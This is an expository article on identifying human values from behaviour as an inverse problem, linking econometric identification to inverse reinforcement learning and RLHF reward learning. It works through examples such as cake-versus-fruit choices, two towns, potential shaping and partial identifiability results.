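# Inferring human values from behaviour as an inverse problem: what the data can and cannot determine

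## Inverse problems, identification and the parts of a choice model

Inferring human values from behaviour means working backwards from what people do, say or choose to what they care about. Several methods of building artificial intelligence (AI) depend on this. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a program infers a reward function from observed behaviour. The function assigns a number to each situation and action to represent what the person values. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers ask people to compare AI outputs, fit a reward function to their answers, and train the AI to score highly on it. Even if the training goes well, an AI trained on the wrong reward function will pursue the wrong things.

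Both methods solve what mathematicians call an inverse problem. Economists faced the same kind of problem when they tried to recover the behaviour of buyers and sellers from market prices, and they developed a test for whether two different causes would have produced exactly the same data. If they would have, more of that data will never show which cause was at work.

### Forward and inverse problems

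A forward problem runs from causes to effects and an inverse problem from effects to causes. *Lecture note on inverse problems and reconstruction methods* (2024) draws the line this way while conceding that an exact definition is hard to give. Blurred photographs are a familiar case. A lens that is out of focus mixes light from neighbouring points of the scene, so anyone who has the sharp scene and knows the lens can compute the blurred photograph. Recovering the sharp scene from the blurred photograph is the inverse problem. Bednarski and Roith (2025), in *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems*, write the relation as

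f = Au + ε

where u is the unknown quantity, A is the forward process (here, the lens), f is the observed data and ε is measurement noise.

The standard conditions for a well-posed problem are attributed to the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard. A solution must exist for any data that might come up, it must be unique, and it must vary continuously with the data, so that a small change in the data cannot make the solution jump. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed.

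A simple camera shows how uniqueness and existence can fail. Suppose a scene has only two points, with brightness 3 and 7, and the camera has one sensor, which records their average, 5. The scene determines the reading, but the reading doesn't determine the scene, because 4 and 6 also average 5, as do 0 and 10. Uniqueness fails because there are two unknowns and one measurement. If the camera instead has three sensors, one for the average and one for each point, and noise makes them read 5, 3 and 8, no pair of numbers fits all three readings, so existence fails. *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems* (2025) makes the general point that a problem with more measurements than unknowns may have no solution, while one with more unknowns than measurements may have many.

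To illustrate stability, suppose the camera has two sensors, one recording the plain average of the two points and the other a mixture of 51% of the left point and 49% of the right. The true readings are 5 and 4.96, which together determine the scene. If noise turns 4.96 into 4.98, the solution moves from 3 and 7 to 4 and 6, so an error of 0.02 in the data becomes an error of 1 in the answer. This camera still meets Hadamard's third condition, because the magnification is large but fixed. The condition can fail when the unknown is a continuous curve. Bednarski and Roith's example is differentiation, which is the problem of recovering a car's speed from a record of the distance it has covered. A ripple of height 0.01 in the distance record, repeating 100 times per unit of time, produces an error of about 6.3 in the speed. A ripple of the same height repeating 1,000 times produces an error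 of about 63, and the error grows without limit as the ripple repeats faster.

The usual remedy is regularisation, which adds a rule for selecting one answer when the data do not determine one, or do not determine it stably. Almasy (2007), in *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics*, explains that mathematicians can often make a solution exist and be unique by enlarging or shrinking the set of allowed solutions, and can restore stability with prior information about the solution, such as that it is smooth. In the one-sensor camera, a rule that selects the smoothest picture returns 5 and 5, while a rule that selects the darkest left side returns 0 and 10. Both fit the sensor reading equally well, and neither is the true scene. Regularisation therefore gives a single answer without adding evidence that it is the right one.

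Relying on a selection rule need not be a fault. Most real scenes are fairly smooth, and an engineer can test the rule by blurring a sharp photograph and comparing the reconstruction with the original. For values there is no original to compare with, so it is much harder to test a selection rule. IRL has used such rules from early on. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the method Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000 first finds a class of reward functions that fit the behaviour, then picks the one that most sharply separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives. A preference for simple explanations is also a selection rule.

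### Identification and estimation

Hadamard's uniqueness condition has a counterpart in statistics. According to Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, statisticians roughly agree that an unknown is identifiable when different values of it always produce different probability distributions of the data. Economists define identifiability by comparing pairs of rival explanations. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, give a clear version of this definition for models in which a person repeatedly picks one of a few options, taking the future into account, as people do when they choose schooling or retirement. A structure, written b, is a complete list of the unknowns: how much the person likes each option, how heavily they discount the future, and how random influences on their choices are distributed. Each structure b implies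 a probability p_d(x; b) that the person picks option d in observed circumstances x.

- Structures b and b′ are observationally equivalent if p_d(x; b) = p_d(x; b′) for every option d and all circumstances x.
- The model is identified if any two observationally equivalent structures are in fact the same structure.

Sample size appears nowhere in these definitions. They concern the probabilities themselves, which an observer could know exactly only after watching for ever.

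The classic case comes from markets. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, credits the economist Philip Wright with recognising it in 1915, when he pointed out that an apparent demand curve for pig iron, which sloped upwards, was really a supply curve traced out by shifts in demand. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, explained the problem with a prankster. Each observation is the price and quantity at which that period's demand and supply lines cross. Suppose that a one-unit rise in price lowers the quantity buyers want by 1 and raises the quantity sellers offer by 1. The prankster adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation and presents the result as the demand equation, in which a one-unit rise in price lowers demand by only a third. He makes a false supply equation from two fifths of the demand equation and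 three fifths of the supply equation, and there a one-unit rise in price raises supply by only a fifth. Every observation that satisfies the true equations also satisfies the false ones. The false demand line still slopes down and the false supply line still slopes up, as economists would expect, so the direction of the slopes does not reveal the error either. A government that used the false equations to predict the effect of a tax would get a wrong answer, and it could not discover the mistake by collecting more data on past prices and quantities.

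Koopmans also showed how to rule out false demand equations. Suppose that rainfall affects the harvest, and therefore supply, but has no direct effect on what buyers want. Any false demand equation that mixes in some of the supply equation will then contain rainfall, which the true one does not. This identifies the demand equation, but not the supply equation. Economists call the assumption that a factor enters one part of a model but not another an exclusion restriction. Koopmans noted that if rain makes no difference to the harvest, the demand equation is no longer identified. If buyers do want different amounts in wet years, the method will return a wrong demand curve without any sign of error.

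Identification can also be partial. In another of Koopmans's examples, the data determine the relative weight of this year's and last year's income in demand but not the effect of price. The one-sensor camera's reading likewise identifies the average brightness but not the brightness of each point. Lewbel defines the identified set as all the values that are observationally equivalent to the true one. Since brightness cannot be negative, the identified set for the camera's left point runs from 0 to 10. A strong enough assumption will shrink such a set to a single value, so identification always depends on the assumptions as well as the data. Lewbel therefore insists that it always requires a model, even in an experiment.

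Estimation is a different task. It deals with the error that comes from having only limited data, and Koopmans separated the two explicitly. An observer first infers the probability distribution behind a finite set of observations, and then infers the economic behaviour behind that distribution. More data helps with the first inference only. Lewbel adds that the study of identification logically comes before estimation, because if an unknown is not identified, no estimator can be relied on to approach its true value as the data grow. (Econometricians often reserve "ill-posed" for problems whose answer is unique but unstable, and Lewbel does so. Hadamard's sense, which also covers problems with many answers or none, is the more useful one for values, where the lack of a unique answer is usually the trouble.)

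### The parts of a choice model

Applying this test to human behaviour requires specifying what corresponds to the lens. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard components. The environment consists of the possible situations, the available actions, and the probability that each action leads to each new situation. For example, a driver who is low on fuel can refuel or drive on. If she drives on, she gets home with probability 0.8 and is stranded with probability 0.2. If she refuels, she is certain to get home, but one step later.

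The reward function specifies what the driver wants, which the environment leaves out. If getting home is worth 10, being stranded −20 and stopping for fuel −1, then driving on is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. The value of refuelling depends on the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. With γ = 0.9, refuelling is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, so it is better than driving on. With γ = 0.4, it is worth only 3, so driving on is better, even though the driver's likes and dislikes are the same. Values like 8 and 4 are usually written Q\*(s, a), the expected total discounted reward from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards.

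A policy is the rule, possibly random, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The decision model is the assumed map from a person's reward function to their policy (Skalse and Abate call it a behavioural model). The simplest one has people always take the best action. Since people make mistakes, many IRL researchers instead assume that people are Boltzmann-rational:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(s, a′))

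where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in s. Better actions are more likely and worse ones still happen. The positive number β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. With γ = 0.9, a driver with β = 0.5 refuels about 88% of the time, and one with β = 1 about 98% of the time. As β approaches 0, her choice approaches a coin toss.

Skalse and Abate count maximal causal entropy as a third standard decision model. Under this model, a person maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random. They suggest that it may capture a traveller who takes a direct train over a slightly faster route with several connections, because a plan that one mistake can ruin is a poor choice for someone who makes mistakes. Cao and colleagues describe this model as entropy regularisation, where "regularisation" refers to something the person is assumed to care about, not to a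 way of choosing among answers to an inverse problem.

These parts fit the equation for the blurred photograph. The reward function is the unknown u, the policy is the data f, and the forward process A is the decision model applied in a particular environment with a particular discount factor. Existence can fail here, as with the camera. A Boltzmann-rational person takes every action at least occasionally, so someone who never takes the bus fits no reward function exactly. Bednarski and Roith call deblurring with a known blur the easiest setting, and an engineer can measure the blur by photographing a test card. The equivalent for people would be a person whose values were already known, and since nobody has one, the decision model has to be assumed.

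Cao and colleagues divide the work as Koopmans did. The observer first estimates the policy by calculating, for each situation, the fraction of times the person took each action. If every situation keeps recurring, these fractions converge to the true probabilities. The inverse problem itself is then to find the reward function, taking the policy as known exactly.

The smallest example has one situation and two actions. Someone is offered cake or fruit on many occasions and takes the cake 73% of the time. The odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1, and their natural logarithm, the log-odds, is about 1. The log-odds are a convenient summary because taking logarithms undoes the exponentials in the Boltzmann formula. Estimation becomes more precise with more data. A standard 95% interval for the log-odds runs from about 0.6 to 1.5 after 100 choices and from about 0.95 to 1.04 after 10,000. With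 unlimited observations, the observer would learn that the log-odds are 1. If the person chooses afresh each time with the same probability, neither the order of the choices nor any other detail of the record adds information.

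## Turning a worry about wrong values into an identification question

A system that learns from examples can learn something other than what its builders meant to teach. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) illustrates this with an old machine-learning parable. Programmers train a classifier to detect tanks hidden among trees, using photographs of empty woods from one day and of woods with tanks from the next. It does very well on held-back photographs from those two days but badly on new ones, because the first day was sunny and the second cloudy, and the classifier has learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Soares fears the same mistake with values. If a training set rates scenes of happy people highly and scenes of suffering poorly, the simplest pattern in it may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are good. A powerful system that learned this pattern might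 build animatronic figures that smile.

An analyst can turn this fear into a question with an answer by writing down four things:

- the data, meaning everything the method observes;
- the unknown, meaning the quantity the method is supposed to recover;
- the decision model, which says what data each value of the unknown would produce;
- the use, meaning the prediction or decision that the answer will serve.

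As in the blurred photograph example, A(u) is the data that a value u of the unknown would produce, and g(u) is the right prediction or decision if u is the true value. The question is whether there are two candidates u and u′ with A(u) = A(u′) but g(u) ≠ g(u′). If there are none, enough data will determine g(u), even if they don't determine u itself. If there are some, more data of the same kind may never determine g(u).

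### The four entries for cake and fruit

For the person who takes the cake 73% of the time, the data are that one probability. The entry should also state the circumstances, which here are the same two snacks each time, eaten immediately. Someone must already have turned raw observation into a record of choices. According to *IRL in General Environments*, IRL work often leaves this step unspecified. For example, a camera records an arm moving towards a plate. If the person was passing the cake to a friend, a record that they chose to eat it is wrong before any inference begins.

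The unknowns are the reward from cake and the reward from fruit. If the decision model is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, the log-odds of 1 equal the difference between the two rewards, so the pairs (1, 0), (6, 5) and (−2, −3) all fit.

Whether that is a problem depends on the use. A caterer deciding how much cake to order needs only the 73%, which every one of these pairs reproduces. A host with room for one snack needs to know which is better, and every pair puts cake ahead. But a friend who wonders whether the person would be better off walking ten minutes for cake or eating fruit at once needs to know how much the person minds the walk, and the record has no walks in it. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) uses the term "value generalization problem" for the task of inferring the rest of a person's values from those that behaviour reveals. It proposes inferring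 values from other values as well as from behaviour, on the grounds that human values have a rational structure.

The host's answer also depends on the decision model. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2018) describes a dieter choosing between a donut and a kale smoothie, and the same numbers work for cake and fruit. System 1, which is fast and automatic, assigns 1 to cake and 0 to fruit. System 2, which is slower and deliberate, takes the diet into account and assigns −1 to cake and 1 to fruit. An option's overall value is its system 2 reward minus ψ times the system 1 reward given up by choosing it, so cake is worth −1 and fruit 1 − ψ. If ψ = 3, fruit is worth −2, which is 1 less than cake. With the same Boltzmann noise as before, the dieter takes the cake 73% of the time.

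Someone who simply likes cake more would leave the same record. Peysakhovich counts system 2's rewards as the person's true ones. That is a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about what counts as a person's values, and no observation of behaviour can supply it. If it is right, the host should put out fruit. An analyst who is unsure which decision model applies has to treat the model as another unknown.

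Different data can help distinguish the dieter from someone who simply loves cake. Suppose the dieter's system 1 multiplies tomorrow's rewards by 0.5 and system 2 multiplies them by 0.9. When ordering a snack for tomorrow, the dieter picks cake only 43% of the time, while the cake lover, with a discount factor of 0.9, still picks it 71% of the time.

Other kinds of data, such as the comparisons used in RLHF, fit the same four entries. Amin, Jiang and Singh study a form of correction in which an AI acts for a person in a series of tasks, and the person demonstrates the behaviour they wanted whenever the AI does worse than they would have.

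| Source | Data | Unknown | Decision model | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | How often the person takes each action in each situation | The reward for each action in each situation | The person is optimal, Boltzmann-rational or maximises causal entropy | Copying the person, predicting them in a new environment, or acting for them |
| Pairwise comparisons | How often people prefer one output to another | The reward for each output | The further one output's reward exceeds the other's, the more often people prefer it | Training an AI to produce high-reward outputs, including ones nobody compared |
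| Corrections | When the person steps in, what they do instead, and what they let pass | The reward function behind the person's own behaviour | The person steps in whenever the AI does worse than they would have | Acting in later tasks without needing correction |

When an AI learns from corrections, a task that passes without comment counts as evidence that the AI did well. That holds only if the supervisor notices and responds to every bad action, and a tired supervisor may miss some or let them pass. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers in practice judge RLHF by how well the model performs particular skills, not by how closely it matches particular values. A reward function learned from comparisons can improve those skills without representing anyone's values.

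### A dictionary between IRL and economics

Economists study much the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice, which covers the models of repeated choice that Magnac and Thesmar analysed. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019) sets out a standard version, and its terms correspond almost one for one to those used in inferring values from behaviour.

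| In IRL | In dynamic discrete choice | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | Flow utility, u\* | What an option is worth at the moment of choice |
| Transition probabilities of the environment | Transition law, Q | How each choice changes the situation |
| Discount factor, γ | Discount factor, β | The weight on rewards one step later |
| Value of an action, Q\* | Choice-specific value, v\* | Reward now plus what is expected to follow |
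| Policy | Choice probabilities, p | How often the person takes each option |
| Boltzmann choice | Logit shocks, ε | The source of randomness in choices |

In IRL, β usually measures how reliably a person picks the better action and Q is a value, but Abbring and Daljord use β for the discount factor and Q to describe the environment.

Logit shocks are random amounts added to the value of each option at each choice, which the person feels but the observer cannot see. The person takes the option with the largest total. Economists usually assume that the shocks are independent draws from the type-1 extreme value distribution, because the gap between two such draws exceeds any number z with probability 1/(1 + e^z). If cake is worth 1 more than fruit, the person takes fruit only when its shock exceeds the cake's by more than 1, which happens with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 27%. With any number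 of options, the result is the Boltzmann formula with its reliability parameter set to 1.

The formulas agree, but the two fields tend to explain the 27% differently. IRL researchers often treat the fruit as a mistake. In the economists' model the person makes no mistakes and wanted fruit more on those occasions, perhaps after a heavy lunch. The choice data are the same either way, but an assistant that always brought cake would be correcting the person's mistakes under the first explanation and bringing the wrong food 27% of the time under the second.

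Once choices have consequences, the formulas differ too. A Boltzmann-rational person, as defined earlier, values a future situation as highly as the best action in it. In Abbring and Daljord's model, the value of a future situation is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of its options' values, known as the McFadden surplus. Suppose tomorrow's menu holds two snacks worth 0 each. The Boltzmann-rational person values the menu at 0, while the person in the economists' model values it at ln 2, or about 0.69, because they will be able to pick the snack with the better shock. The exact counterpart of the economists' model in IRL is maximal causal entropy, for which Cao and colleagues derive the same logarithm from the bonus for keeping choices random.

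This dictionary lets each field use the other's results. Econometricians have known since the 1990s that choice data alone do not identify the discount factor, and applied researchers usually fix it at a plausible value such as 0.95. IRL researchers do the same when they take γ as given. Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021), in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, apply the framework to competing firms, with profit in place of reward, and face the same problem with the discount factor. Some recent work belongs to both fields. Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2024) estimate what economists call a "structural model" of a person's decisions, using the same input as an IRL method, a history of actions and visited states.

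### Where the question came from

Control engineers were the first to ask this question. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, started from an optimal policy and the constraints on it, looked for the criterion that would lead to that policy, and found solutions in some simple cases. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed the general problem of finding all the performance indices for which a given control law is optimal. A control law is a policy, and a performance index corresponds to a reward function. For example, an autopilot that turns the rudder in proportion to its error in heading might be optimal for several different trade-offs between straying off course and wearing out the rudder. Kalman's problem was to find the whole set of such trade-offs, which is the identified set. His complete analysis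 covered only linear systems with a linear control law, quadratic costs and a single control variable.

Cao and colleagues look at how economists have studied the question. In 1976 Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa tried to infer how a person ranks outcomes from choices with immediate results, as with the cake. Two years later Thomas Sargent studied a version that unfolds over time, using changes in labour demand. John Rust's work from 1987 onwards shaped the model that Abbring and Daljord use, including the assumption that the shocks affect what happens next only through the choice. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people change their decision rules when government policy changes, so a rule fitted to past behaviour can fail after a reform. To predict behaviour under new conditions, economists therefore need the preferences that produced the rule.

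Stuart Russell brought the question to machine learning in 1998 and already saw that it was ill-posed. If people always choose the best action, for instance, a reward function that gives every action the same number fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) calls this "degeneracy". It gives two reasons for wanting a reward function: to teach a machine a skill by demonstration, and to find out what a natural system is optimising. Degeneracy is often tolerable when teaching a skill, because a machine that is learning to drive can use any reward function that produces good driving on the roads where it will drive.

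Writers on AI alignment later applied the same mathematics to a more demanding goal. *What is ambitious value learning?* defines ambitious value learning as learning, from human behaviour, an explicit utility function that captures what humans care about, so that an AI optimising it can make the world better for people than they could themselves. Much IRL research instead aims at imitation, which at best matches human performance. The essay assumes unlimited computing power and data, enough that observers could put a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of their life so far, and watch what they do. These assumptions remove estimation error, leaving the identification question of whether behaviour determines the utility function.

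The decision model is the hard part, because an AI that is to do better than people must know which of their actions are mistakes. In the comments below the essay, a reader suggests first learning how a person wants their life to go while they work out their values, then learning the full utility function only from lives that go that way. The essay's author replies that this also assumes a decision model, in which anything people do may be a mistake except what they say about how they want their life to go. But people might be wrong about that too. For example, they might ask for freedom from manipulation when they would be better off letting an AI argue with them about what they care about. The reader concedes that they are almost certainly mistaken about how they want their own life to go.

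### Mistakes in setting up the question

Analysts sometimes mistake a shortage of data for an identification problem. If the uncertainty shrinks as more data of the same kind arrive, as the interval for the log-odds of cake did between 100 choices and 10,000, the problem is a shortage of data. A Bayesian analysis makes this easy to check. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman, 2015) describes an approach in which the analyst gives each candidate set of values a prior probability and updates it on the observed choices. Suppose the analyst assumes that β = 1 and starts with independent normal priors on the rewards from cake and fruit, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After 10,000 choices, the standard deviation for the difference between the rewards falls from 1.41 to about 0.02, while the standard deviation for their average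 stays at 0.71. A thousand more photographs from the same two days would not help the tank classifier, but a few photographs of tanks in sunshine would.

When nobody states what the inferred preferences will be used for, two people can draw opposite conclusions from the same result and both be right. One says the cake data reveal the person's preferences because she is thinking of the host, while the other says they don't because he is thinking of the friend with the ten-minute walk. A less obvious case arises when economists set the utility of one reference option to zero. Abbring and Daljord point out that no data can refute this choice without further restrictions, yet it can change what the model predicts in new circumstances. It is harmless for describing past behaviour but may be harmful for planning a reform.

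When a method recovers the wrong reward function, people often blame the algorithm and replace it, even when the problem is a gap in the data. If the new method returns 6 and 5 for cake and fruit where the old one returned 1 and 0, and both reproduce the 73% exactly, the methods differ only in how they pick among equal fits. To tell the two problems apart, the analyst can give the algorithm the exact policy instead of a sample. If it still fits badly, the algorithm is at fault. If it fits perfectly and the answer is still wrong, a better algorithm for the same problem will not help, and the analyst has to look at the data or the decision model.

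Finally, we can still learn something about a quantity that the data do not identify, though people read "not identified" as "nothing can be learned". The cake record does not identify either reward, but under the Boltzmann model it does identify which is larger. Abbring and Daljord study how people respond today to something that changes only their future costs, such as a regulation that takes effect later. They prove that these responses in general leave several possible discount factors, though only finitely many once values very close to 1 are ruled out. Applied economists often assume that the responses determine a single value. Suppose the possible values for a group of firms are 0.6 and 0.9, and a rebate paid next year will persuade them to buy cleaner equipment if their discount factor is above 0.5. A government can then predict that the rebate will work without knowing which value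 is correct.

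## What stays undetermined when the way people decide is known

The dieter and the cake lover left the same record, and the analyst could not tell them apart without knowing which decision model applied. Suppose the analyst now knows the model, the exact probability of each action in each situation, the transition probabilities and the discount factor. Watching more behaviour or developing a better theory of human error will not settle whatever is still undetermined.

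### People who always choose the best action

A world with two situations is enough to show the problem. A person lives in one of two towns, A and B. Each morning they either stay or move to the other town, and a move always succeeds. The discount factor is 0.9. Suppose the person never makes mistakes and cares only about which town they are in. They always leave A and stay in B.

The obvious explanation is that they like B better. But if both towns are worth 5 to them, or both are worth 0, no action is better than any other, so leaving A and staying in B is as good as anything else they could do. This is the degeneracy that *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* pointed out, and the same paper describes the whole set of reward functions that make an observed policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate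 the condition as

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

Here R lists the reward of each situation, P_π holds the probabilities of moving between situations under the observed policy, P_a holds the same probabilities for someone who always takes action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the total discounted reward the person collects starting from each situation if they keep acting as observed. The condition requires this total to be at least as high, on average, after the observed action as after any other action.

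For the two towns, the condition reduces to R(B) ≥ R(A). Half of all possible pairs (R(A), R(B)) satisfy this, including (0, 1), (3, 4), (−2, 70) and every pair of equal numbers. In a larger world, each action the person passes up in a situation adds an inequality and narrows the set further, but R = 0 always satisfies them all, because it turns every inequality into 0 ≥ 0.

An indifferent person may do anything, including exactly what someone with strong preferences would do. Amin and Singh explain that an algorithm which always recognised indifferent people would therefore sometimes misjudge people who do have preferences. For this reason, they require algorithms to succeed only for people whose rewards are not constant.

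Like a constant reward, the following reward function explains any behaviour. It gives the same positive reward in every situation for whatever the person does there, and zero for anything else. Cao and colleagues mention a version in which the reward can differ between situations, but that version can fail. If staying in A gives 0.01 and staying in B gives 100, a person who always stays in A is not behaving optimally, because moving to B would soon bring in far more.

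### One free number for each situation

Noise in a person's choices makes their rewards easier to infer. Under a constant reward function, a Boltzmann-rational person would take cake half the time, so a record of 73% rules that function out. The frequencies of a noisy person's choices give an equation for how much better one action is than another, whereas an optimal person's choices give only an inequality, that one action is at least as good as another.

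Cao and colleagues worked out exactly what these equations leave open for a person who maximises causal entropy, the decision model that adds a bonus for keeping choices random. Let π(a|s) be the observed probability of action a in situation s, T(s′|s, a) the probability that the action leads to situation s′, and λ the noise parameter, which is the inverse of β. Now choose any numbers v(s), one for each situation. According to their Theorem 1, exactly one reward function f produces the observed policy and makes v(s) the value of being in each situation:

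f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

The sum runs over all the situations s′ that might follow. Any choice of v gives a reward function that fits the record perfectly.

Under this decision model, λ log π(a|s) equals the total value of taking action a in situation s minus the value of the situation. The total value of the action is its immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of what follows. Substituting the second equation into the first and solving for the immediate reward gives the formula, so no reward function of any other form can fit.

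It remains to show that every choice of v works. Suppose a person has the reward function f that the formula gives for some v. The true value to them of being in a situation s might differ from v(s). Cao and colleagues show that the gap in any situation lies between γ times the smallest and γ times the largest gap one step later. With γ = 0.9, the largest gap anywhere is therefore at most 0.9 times itself, so it can't be positive. The smallest gap is at least 0.9 times itself, so it can't be negative. The gap is therefore zero in every situation, and the person's true values are v.

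Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With n situations and k actions, there are n × k unknown rewards. The record supplies k probabilities in each situation, but they sum to 1, so only k − 1 are independent. That leaves n × k − n × (k − 1) = n rewards undetermined, one for each situation. Magnac and Thesmar made a similar count for economists' models in 2002. A world with 1,000 situations and 10 actions has 10,000 rewards, and a complete record of behaviour in it leaves 1,000 numbers free. The cake record has a single situation, so it leaves one number free, the common amount by which (1, 0) and (6, 5) differ.

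In the two-town example, different choices of the free numbers v give different reward functions for the same behaviour. Suppose the noise parameter is 1 and the person, in either town, stays half the time and moves half the time. Setting v to 0 for both towns gives every choice a reward of −0.69, the logarithm of one half. I'll call this the flat reward function because a person who has it does not care where they are or what they do. (The −0.69 cancels the bonus of 0.69 that this decision model gives for each toss of a fair coin.) Setting v to 10 for A and 0 for B gives a lopsided reward function.

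| Choice | Flat reward | Lopsided reward | 0.9 × value of next town, lopsided case | Total, lopsided case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | −0.69 | 0.31 | 9 | 9.31 |
| Leave A | −0.69 | 9.31 | 0 | 9.31 |
| Stay in B | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Leave B | −0.69 | −9.69 | 9 | −0.69 |

In the lopsided case, each town's two totals are equal, so the person again picks each action half the time. The logarithm of the sum of the exponentials also gives the intended values, 9.31 + 0.69 = 10 in A and −0.69 + 0.69 = 0 in B.

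Someone with the flat reward function moves between the towns at random because they are indifferent. Someone with the lopsided one gets a reward of 9.31 each time they leave A and −9.69 each time they leave B, but behaves the same way, because what they gain or lose now by moving is exactly offset by the worse or better position they end up in. For this person, being in A is worth 10 more than being in B. A reward function that makes B worth 10 more, or one that gives any other difference, fits the behaviour equally well. The behaviour reveals the sum of an action's immediate reward and the value of what it leads to, and further observation cannot separate the two.

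The person in this example looks ahead forever. Cao and colleagues find the same ambiguity when the choices end on a known date, if rewards may change from day to day. If rewards stay the same every day and the observer knows what the ending itself is worth, choices in the final days can remove most of the ambiguity. On the last day there is no future left to weigh against the present, so the person with lopsided rewards would leave A with probability 99.99%, while the one with flat rewards would leave with probability 50%. The method also requires that the person can reach enough different situations before the end. When it works, it determines the rewards except for a constant added to all of them.

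### Potential shaping and the rest of the ambiguity

The flat and lopsided reward functions differ by a change that was already familiar. In 1999 Ng and colleagues studied a way to give a learning program extra rewards as hints without changing what it ought to do. Their method, potential shaping, assigns a number Φ(s) to each situation and replaces the reward R for going from s to s′ by action a with

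R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A person going from s to s′ now gets an extra γΦ(s′) and on the next step loses Φ(s′), which discounting shrinks to γΦ(s′), so the two cancel. Over an endless sequence of steps, only the −Φ of the starting state remains. All plans that start in the same state therefore change in value by the same amount, and their order stays the same. Setting Φ to −10 for A and 0 for B turns the flat reward function into the lopsided one. Without the bonus for randomness, staying in A forever is worth −6.93 under the flat rewards and 3.07 under the lopsided ones. Leaving at once and staying in B is also worth −6.93 under the flat rewards and 9.31 − 6.24 = 3.07 under the lopsided ones.

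Ng and colleagues proved that potential shaping preserves the best policies whatever the environment's transition probabilities. But Cao and colleagues note that shaping does not generate all the reward functions that lead to a given policy in a fixed environment. Observing behaviour in only one environment therefore leaves many more reward functions possible than potential shaping describes.

Choices also leave undetermined how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes. The driver who was low on fuel had an 80% chance of getting home, worth 10, and a 20% chance of being stranded, worth −20, for an average of 4. Rewards of 5 for getting home that way and 0 for being stranded also average 4, so a driver who dreads being stranded and one who does not mind it would make the same choices on this road. Skalse and Abate use the term S′-redistribution for any change that moves reward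 among an action's possible outcomes while keeping the average the same. It also allows any reward for outcomes that never happen. Cao and colleagues do not need it because they attach a single reward to each action in each situation, which records only the average.

A more detailed record of the person's choices cannot resolve the ambiguity that redistribution creates. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that anything computed from a quantity leaves the reward function at least as ambiguous as the quantity itself does. A Boltzmann-rational person's policy depends on rewards only through the action values Q\*(s, a), which already average over outcomes. Someone who knew the driver's Q\* therefore still could not tell whether she dreads the roadside. They could, however, detect potential shaping,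 because it lowers every action value in a situation by Φ(s). In the two towns, they could tell whether being in A is worth more than being in B.

Skalse and Abate put these pieces together into a complete classification for the three standard decision models.

| Decision model | Changes to the reward function that leave the record the same | What all the fitting reward functions agree on in the observed environment |
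|---|---|---|
| Optimal, with every best action showing up in the record | Give each situation any new value, adjust the best actions to achieve exactly that value, and put every other action anywhere below it | Which policies are best |
| Boltzmann-rational | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | How all policies rank, from best to worst |
| Maximal causal entropy | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | How all policies rank, from best to worst |

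The two noisy models leave the same ambiguity in the reward function. In the example of the two towns, a Boltzmann-rational person, who gets no bonus for variety, also stays and moves equally often under both the flat and the lopsided rewards. The models may disagree about which reward functions fit a particular record, because they value future choices differently, as with tomorrow's menu of two snacks. But once the analyst has found one reward function that fits under either model, the same changes lead from it to all the others that fit under that model.

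The row for optimal people depends on an assumption about how they choose between equally good options, which optimality alone does not specify. In the example where the person always leaves A and stays in B, constant rewards fitted because the observer could not rule out that staying in A would have been just as good. If people are known to take each of their equally good options sometimes, then an action that never appears must be worse, and constant rewards fit only someone who sometimes takes every available action. Skalse and Abate show that without some such assumption, the record does not even determine which policies are best.

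Even with ties out of the way, optimal people reveal less than noisy ones. In the two towns, an optimal person's unchosen actions could be worse by 0.01 or by 1,000. Someone who always takes cake from a plate of cake, fruit and bread leaves no clue about whether they would rather have fruit or bread. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 who takes cake 67% of the time, fruit 24% and bread 9% reveals the order and also the gaps, which are 1 between each option and the next. Skalse and Abate prove that an optimal person's record generally leaves the full ranking of policies open, except in the tiny world of one situation and two actions, where there is only one comparison to make. (Particular records can still settle it, for instance if the person takes both cake and fruit and never bread.)

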